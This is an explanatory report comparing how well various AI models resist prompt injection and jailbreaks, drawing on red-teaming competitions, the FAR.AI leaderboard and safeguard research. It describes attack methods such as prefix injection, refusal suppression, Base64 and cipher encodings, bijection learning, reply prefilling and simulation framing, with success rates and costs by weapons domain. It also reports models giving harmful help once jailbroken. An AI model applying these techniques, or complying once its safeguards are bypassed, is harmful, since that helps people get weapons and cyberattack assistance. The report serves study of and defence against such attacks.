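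This comparison is uneven because Kimi K2 Thinking can't process images and so didn't take part in the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was at its weakest. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios and 8.9% of the time in the tool-use ones. Without computer use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have had the highest attack success rate of any model, but by a much smaller margin. A rerun of saved attacks gives some idea of the remaining gap. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking, although Kimi was again the only model not tested on computer use.

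CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a similar but more careful reading. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency, and helped plan the analysis. The paper reports that the models "differed sharply" in how many attacks succeeded, and that the success rate did not correlate uniformly with capability. The word "uniformly" allows for the possibility that capability helps in some model families and not in others, which fits the data better than a claim of no relation.

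Neither competition collected information about how the developers trained their models, so the conclusion that training matters more is an inference from the variation that GPQA scores don't explain. That variation could also reflect skills that GPQA doesn't test, such as keeping track of who wrote which part of a long conversation.

### Differences within a developer's range

The results for the Claude models most clearly support the idea that capability helps. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, followed by Sonnet 4.5 and then Haiku 4.5. But much of the difference came from concealment. Once an attack had made the model act, Haiku's reply met the concealment criteria 41.9% of the time, Sonnet's 37.1% and Opus's 23.7%. Dividing the overall success rates by these figures suggests that Haiku carried out the harmful action in about 3.1% of attempts,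 Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. The order is the same, but Haiku was only about one and a half times as likely as Opus to act, compared with more than two and a half times by the official measure.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Nova 2 Lite belongs to a later generation, so Amazon may have changed the safety training as well.

The same problem affects the most striking improvement, Google's. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the competition, but the organisers included it when they reran the saved attacks. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

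Part of that gap could come from how the organisers chose the attacks. The organisers included 344 of the 2,679 attacks because those had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none of the attacks in the set had been developed against Gemini 3 Pro. This can't account for most of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it about 37% of the time, still more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

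It is much harder to say whether Gemini 3 Pro was more robust because it was more capable. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 challenge, and Gray Swan gave its sponsors the full set of attacks to test their next models. Google could have used these or similar attacks to improve Gemini 3 Pro's defences. Comparing successive models can't separate any such improvement from any effect of capability.

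### Attacks that work on other models

The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. The success rate was 1% to 5% for attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4, and zero for those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model with downloadable weights.

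The 2025 challenge showed a similar pattern. Attacks that worked on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most likely to work on other models, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were the most vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the challenge, Zou says that between 15% and 50% of attacks worked on other models. Models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, as expected if they had similar training.

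The organisers of the injection competition suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Other models have the same weakness, so the attack works on them too. Simpler tricks work only on models with little training against them.

The asymmetry could also arise if attacks differ only in strength and each model falls to any attack above a certain strength. An attack that beats the hardest model would then beat the easier ones, but most attacks that beat an easy model would be too weak for the hardest. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 didn't always work on other models, but this may be because attacks often failed even when the organisers repeated them on the model they had beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat rate was only 50% or somewhat higher.

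Under either explanation, a model's rank doesn't depend closely on its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition, yet the saved attacks worked on it almost as often as on Qwen3 VL 235B (45% versus 53%).

The asymmetry also biases fixed sets of attacks. Most of the successful attacks in such a set were found against weak models, because attacks on those models succeed more often. The set then makes the most robust models look safer than they would be against someone attacking them directly. Only 2.5% of the saved attacks worked on Opus 4.5, or about 67 attempts, and up to 44 of those could have been repeats of attacks that had already succeeded against it.

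A few attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One participant in the injection competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. A single effective method can therefore change the results for many models at once. Attack success rates against two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants found attacks of this kind.

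### Newer models

The organisers planned further competitions every quarter. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a new challenge, dated October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes, but no results have appeared yet.

For newer models, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. According to TechFeed, it has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and covers the same three settings as the injection competition. Anthropic had previously used the attacks from the 2025 challenge, but stopped because its models had become almost immune to them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July 2026:

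| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Within the GPT-5.6 range, more capable versions are also more robust. Attacks on Sol, the most capable version, succeeded less than half as often as attacks on Luna. The attack success rate barely fell between generations, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

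Anthropic's most capable model was not quite its most robust. Claude Opus 5 did 0.6 percentage points better than Claude Mythos 5, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards.

The differences between developers are much larger. An attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, and even Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, was far harder to break than Sol. Meta's Llama models were among the easiest to break in 2025, but a year later its Muse Spark had the best result of any model from outside Anthropic.

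## How developers' safeguards account for the differences

Safeguards could plausibly explain the large differences between developers in the two competitions, but neither competition tested this. Tests that run the same attacks on several developers' finished products, including external protections, give stronger evidence. The strongest evidence comes from cases where a developer changed the safeguards but not the model.

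### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for security flaws in AI systems, ran the same 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found large numbers of universal jailbreaks for two of the four models and none for the other two.

The team built the attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request itself, for example as the missing part of a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add supporting context, such as a false claim of authority, and 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The last six are follow-up messages that ask for more detail. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million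 valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team fixed all the attacks in advance because methods that adapt to a model's refusals, though stronger, are too expensive to run at this scale.

The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these to check that they had little legitimate use. The other half openly state a harmful purpose.

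The team tested in stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, it went on to 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, to the full 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. For a reply to count as a success, three automated judges had to find that it complied, answered the actual request, and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

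| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

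Without a jailbreak, the four models looked much more alike. The team sent each plain request to each model ten times and counted the model as complying with a request if any of the ten replies was harmful. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

### What the prices mean

The average cost in the table is the amount the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what such an attacker would spend, assuming a quick test of each candidate on eight requests and a full test, on 103, for those that pass. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

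c × (8 + 95s) × n × r

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the quick test, and n is the average number of candidates the attacker works through before one succeeds. The factor r is 1 or more and corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to come across than ten different tricks. If a tenth of the candidates pass the quick test, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average instead of 103.

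By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in four of the five domains, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, but that figure appears to be the simple average, so it isn't comparable with the $206 from the stricter method.

The figure for the two robust models, Fable 5 and Sol, is a lower bound of about $14,200. It is the same for every model and domain in which the team found no universal jailbreak, so it reflects how far the team searched and can't show which of the two models is harder to break. If none of 1,000 random attack combinations is a universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations are. Among 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work.

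Adaptive attackers would also do better. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave discusses how hard OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are to break. The estimate given is that a determined expert would need weeks, so the models can be broken, but doing so would cost far more than $58.

### Other comparisons from 2026

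FAR.AI's earlier test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, found an even sharper contrast between plain and disguised requests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three attacks succeeded 99.6% to 100% of the time across all domains. The most successful attack took about 15 minutes of work because it reused, without changes, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

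*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives almost the opposite impression of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across the eight models with downloadable weights that it tested, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The share fell for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

Several things could explain the disagreement. MLCommons averaged over eleven attacks, some of them weak, whereas FAR.AI reported three that worked. In the MLCommons test, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, but encoding tricks and small changes to the text did so only 12% to 15% of the time. A model may also refuse anything that looks like a well-known jailbreak, regardless of the request it contains, or fail to understand the altered text.

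The automated judge is another problem, because it rated 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set as unsafe. Its error rate on the whole benchmark must have been lower, or at least 37.9% of all replies would have counted as unsafe. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most, so the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown. The FAR.AI result is better evidence of what an attacker could do to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since an attacker would use the jailbreak that works and ignore the average.

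For the newest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model was about four times as easy to break as OpenAI's best on chemical weapons and about twice as easy on biological ones. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in the same month, attackers succeeded in 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on which of the 24 models they targeted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break. Terra was less capable than Sol in the GPT-5.6 range, so GPT-6.1 Terra was probably not OpenAI's most capable model.

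Rankings of models' security and capability on the same date also partly agree. The security company F5 publishes a monthly index of how easily common jailbreaks and prompt injections manipulate a model. According to F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered the August index first on both security and capability, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. The same index shows models with downloadable weights catching up with closed ones in capability, but not in security. If greater capability made models more secure, the security gap should have narrowed too.

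Part of that second gap comes from a difference between products. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable models locally, with no safeguard classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker can do the same, but it means that a closed model's score includes protections that downloadable models are tested without.

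### Refusal training and why it can be shallow

In ordinary refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar refusals. Once a reply begins with an apology, the most natural continuation is a refusal, so training can succeed on its own examples by changing little beyond the first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had changed models' behaviour mostly in those opening words.

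One of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited this weakness. DeepSeek's service lets a user write the start of the model's reply. Struppek and colleagues used that feature to make it look as though the model had already judged the request safe, and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Refusals can also depend too much on how a request is worded. When FAR.AI tested the four flagship models without a jailbreak, none complied with any request that stated a harmful purpose. Grok 4.5's 15 failures were all on technical requests that gave no purpose. But Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that once a jailbreak was in place, requests with an openly harmful purpose were barely harder to get answered than the others. The models had learned to react strongly to stated bad intent, and the jailbreak removed that reaction.

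The weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, could tell that the requests were harmful but still answered them under attack. When Timm and colleagues asked each model to classify every request without answering it, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all 360 as harmful and Grok 4.5 rated 359. Some of these ratings came from external filters, because a blocked question counted as a "harmful" rating. In the cyber and explosives domains, however, both services' filters had let every plain request through to the model, so the ratings there probably came from the models themselves. A more capable model might recognise harm more reliably, but that would do little for models that already recognise nearly all of it.

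### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, collects the attempts that succeed, adds them to the training data with a refusal as the correct reply, and repeats the process on the retrained model. The data also needs harmless requests that resemble attacks, or the model learns to refuse everything unusual. Because people can't write enough attacks, OpenAI has automated part of the work by training one model to attack another.

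A related method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the developer's rules before it answers. Gleave thinks the model then makes better decisions about refusing and leaves a written record of its reasoning that a separate monitor can check.

The DeepSeek case shows what happens when a developer doesn't do enough of this work. A public jailbreak for the previous model is about the easiest attack to include in training, yet it worked every time on the new one.

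Adversarial training has limited coverage because it works best on attacks that resemble those in the training data, and FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone give more than 100 million combinations. A developer can also inflate benchmark scores by training a model to react to the style of well-known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests this as one possible reason for its odd results and proposes testing separately whether a model refuses because of the jailbreak or because of the request.

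### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier has a simpler task than the model it protects. It only has to decide whether a text contains something forbidden, without having to be helpful or follow the user's instructions, so an attacker has fewer ways to influence it.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made them. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then uses the list to write many example conversations, including translated and disguised ones, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

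In an automated test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%. Both versions used the same Claude model, so differences in model capability can't explain any of the improvement.

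*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which mainly reduces these drawbacks. A classifier that needs little computing power screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The second classifier reads the request and the reply together, which helps with attacks in which each looks harmless by itself. Some of the screening uses the model's internal activity, which the system computes anyway. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that runs the second classifier on everything, and it refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

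Adding classifiers helps most when they and the model fail for different reasons. If an attack gets past the model 10% of the time and a classifier 5% of the time, and these failures are independent, it gets past both 0.5% of the time. The failures are rarely independent, however. Gleave warns that classifiers that read a model's internal activity need little computation but share some of the model's weaknesses, so an attack that fools the model may fool the classifier too.

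If Gleave could add only one layer of safeguards, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole conversation, and he would make the model reason in writing before it answers. FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak a model, but they find it very hard to keep the model from mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

### False refusals

The main drawback of a strict classifier is that it also flags harmless questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm.

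SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeats the same biology test on released models to see how their refusals change. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, while most other scores in the test stayed flat. A jailbreak result for a hosted model can therefore go out of date even if the developer doesn't release a new version.

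Developers can maintain a wide safety margin more easily in biology than in computer security. Few customers need help with dangerous viruses, but many pay for help with code, and writing a tool that hides deep inside an operating system is similar to writing a hardware driver. This may be one reason protection against cyber misuse still varies so much between developers.

### Monitoring accounts

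Classifiers judge one exchange or, at most, one conversation at a time. A developer can also look for patterns across an account's activity and ban users who keep trying to get harmful help. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Such announcements show that developers catch some misuse, but they don't show how much goes undetected.

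In principle, bans should make repeated attempts much more expensive. FAR.AI's prices don't include this because they cover only what the attacker pays to use the model. But Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers make it easy to get another account. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts from China, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. Gleave proposes a minimum deposit for new accounts, which would make each ban more expensive for attackers without requiring users to prove their identity.

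Developers can also act much earlier by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists this among five current practices. Removing the material limits what a jailbroken model can reveal, but doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak.

### The same model with different safeguards

Comparisons between developers always involve different models, so differences in capability could partly explain the results. That is much harder to argue when the model stays the same, as in the Constitutional Classifiers test. In another such case, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other kinds of harm. The developer had concentrated its protections on a narrow set of biological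 requests.

FAR.AI's results show the same pattern in more detail. The table gives the share of plain requests that each service blocked before the model began to answer, averaged over the two kinds of request. It also gives the stricter estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
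| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both models resisted every attack in biology, where their services blocked most requests, but were easy to jailbreak in every other area. Capability is unlikely to explain the difference, since each model would have to understand biology far better than chemistry.

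Blocking requests before the model answers explains only part of the difference. Grok 4.5's service blocked 39% of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still its easiest domain to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only about 1% of them, yet no attack in the test produced a universal jailbreak. Sol's protection in chemistry must come mostly from its training or from checks on its output.

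The judges' errors also complicate the comparison. In biology, the judges missed a third of the real successes, so an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate was probably lower for the strongest attacks, since the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. It also found some in explosives, where the judges' 27% miss rate should have made them nearly impossible to detect. Even so, "no universal jailbreaks in biology" is a weaker result than it sounds. Human reviewers confirmed 60 successful attacks on single biology requests to Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

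Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions built on the same underlying model but with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards also refused every request.

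These were plain requests, so the test measured refusals, not jailbreak resistance. It still shows how little the underlying model's ability determined the outcome. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, had refused such requests with its classifiers off. The newer model was also highly capable but mostly didn't refuse until OpenAI corrected it, which took about a week.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards also changed after its release. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the model, after a report of a jailbreak that produced help with hacking. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that sends suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in F5's *Adversarial tales*, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also catches some legitimate coding requests. FAR.AI tested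 Fable 5 two weeks after its return, so its result includes the effect of this classifier.

Davies also compares two models released six months apart. The Institute's testers jailbroke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew, and needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the model changed along with the safeguards. But the time needed rose at least fortyfold, far more than one would expect from the slight tendency of more capable models to do better in the 2025 competition.

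### Whether money explains both

Safeguards and capability may not be competing explanations, because the richest developers can pay for both expensive training and expensive protections such as classifiers, attack teams and a year of testing. Capable models should therefore tend to be well protected even if capability itself does nothing for robustness. The two models that held out in FAR.AI's test fit this explanation well, since their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also make some of the most capable models in the world.

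Differences in resources explain Google's results poorly. Google is far richer than Anthropic, yet its flagship was open to universal jailbreaks at $278 each. It also had the expertise, since the same model resisted every attack in biology. xAI is also well funded, and the changes between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 show that its effort went into biology. The number of universal jailbreaks among the expert-built attacks fell from ten to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in every other domain.

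Cohere is much smaller than Meta, but in the 2025 competition its modest Command R model was harder to break than Meta's largest Llama model.

FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have installed classifiers. The fact that people who download the model can remove any external protection therefore doesn't excuse DeepSeek. The company has less money than its American competitors, but blocking one jailbreak that was already public would have cost very little.

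Developers' priorities explain these cases better than their budgets do. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as an emergency and another replies that fixing it is not on its roadmap. Almost all developers put biology first because their early voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and because experts can distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones more clearly in biology than in chemistry.

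Some developers have also had longer to improve their safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defences for ChatGPT Agent in July, so both had been improving their systems for about a year when FAR.AI tested them. Gleave estimates that safeguards take roughly a year to be ready for general use, so some of the gap may close as other developers catch up. Capability and robustness could then become more closely correlated across developers, simply because every leading model would have good safeguards.

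## Attacks that exploit instruction-following and decoding skill

Safeguards have to cover everything a model can understand, and that range grows as models improve. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) built an influential explanation of jailbreaks on this problem. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, through competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the specific reasons for these failures are insufficiently understood.

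### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible. A competing-objectives attack makes them conflict, so the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

Wei and colleagues tested two simple attacks that exploit instruction-following. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal would then be an odd way to continue. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

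Each attack had a control. GPT-4 complied with 22% of harmful requests under prefix injection, but with only 6% when told to begin its response with a plain greeting instead. Refusal suppression worked on 25% of requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The attacks' success therefore depended on the content of the added instructions.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve this problem because it comes from the training objective. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, that method maximises

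reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. The reward reflects human ratings, including ratings of safety, while the other terms keep the model close to what it learned earlier. Safety is therefore always one consideration among several.

Training a model on several objectives can create conflicts between them, but we can't infer from this how often the model will resolve them badly. Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 on several objectives, yet prefix injection never worked on it. A developer can give refusals more weight or include these conflicts in the training data.

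### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to understand a request in a form that it has rarely or never seen refused.

The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably contained few harmful requests written that way. Rare languages, Morse code and unusual output formats could expose the same gap in safety training.

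GPT-4 complied with 34% of harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The rate was 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. Encoding the reply helps the attack because a model generates each token based on what it has already written, so readable harmful words at the start of a reply may still prompt a refusal.

An attacker can exploit both weaknesses together. The strongest combination that Wei and colleagues tested, which included prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. None of these three techniques alone worked on more than 38% of requests to either model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to newer defences. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because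 the combination is too unlike anything in the model's safety training.

### Attacks that worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand as harmful help, a refusal or unclear. In most unclear replies, the model had misunderstood the request or gone off topic.

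| Result | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request: harmful help | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play jailbreak: harmful help | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64: harmful help | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Base64: unclear | 91% | 0% | 6% |
| At least one attack worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Jailbreak prompts encoded in Base64 worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't decode them. The more complicated combinations of attacks also failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

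The same table shows that GPT-4 was harder to break with the role-play jailbreak. The data therefore show that greater capability closed off some attacks and made others possible. They don't show that GPT-4 was more vulnerable overall, because at least one attack succeeded for every request to every model.

Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. This training did not stop attacks that encoded requests in Base64. On a separate set of 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 99% of requests on Claude v1.3 and 96% on GPT-4.

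### Ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested the role of decoding skill more directly in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. They told a model to communicate in a cipher, explained how the cipher worked and gave three examples of enciphered harmful exchanges. They then sent an enciphered request and used a program to decode the reply.

The table gives their English results for questions about crime. Replies, including refusals, counted as valid if they were natural and relevant. The percentage of unsafe replies is out of all replies, valid or not.

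| Encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (character codes) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet) | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| "SelfCipher" (no actual encoding) | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

With the ASCII cipher, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies almost twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a valid reply only about half the time. Dividing each model's unsafe rate by its valid rate gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. This calculation is rough because the validity figures come from samples of 50 replies, but it suggests that the two models were about equally unsafe when they decoded the cipher, and that GPT-4 decoded it more often.

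SelfCipher needs another explanation because it uses ordinary English throughout and merely tells the model that it is an expert in a code. Both models could reply normally, but GPT-4 was almost twice as likely to give an unsafe answer. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the mention of a code with the word "English", GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. They think that telling a model to communicate in something other than natural language can itself bypass safety training. SelfCipher looks more like a competing-objectives attack, in which GPT-4 did worse because it followed the role and the examples more closely.

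The harmful examples were also essential to most of the results. When harmless examples replaced them, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell to 2.0% for ASCII and 25.6% for the Caesar cipher. The cipher results therefore partly measure how readily a model imitates examples in its prompt, a tendency that many-shot attacks also exploit.

A model can read an encoded request and still respond safely. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid ASCII replies 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. GPT-4 understood more Chinese requests written as Unicode character codes than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, yet gave fewer unsafe replies (10.7% compared with 26.6%). A model needs enough capability to decode the request, but whether it then refuses most plausibly depends on its safety training.

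### Bijection learning

Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers that no model could have seen in pretraining, such as a random rearrangement of the alphabet. These failed, even with more than ten examples. A year later, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) made the idea work on newer models in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*.

A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from letters to other letters or to numbers. The researchers generated a random mapping, taught it to the model with a long series of examples and then sent a harmful request in the new code. If the attack failed, they could generate another mapping and try again. They could also adjust the difficulty by changing more or fewer of the 26 letters, or by replacing letters with numbers, which was harder for models.

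The attack worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty, which the models could still follow but were less likely to refuse. The models recognised and refused requests when the code was too close to English, and produced nonsense when it was too difficult.

The table gives results on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. For comparison, the last column gives the combined result for 11 older encodings, with a request counted as broken if any of them worked.

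| Target | Best code found | Attempts | Bijection learning | Older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 letters changed to other letters | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
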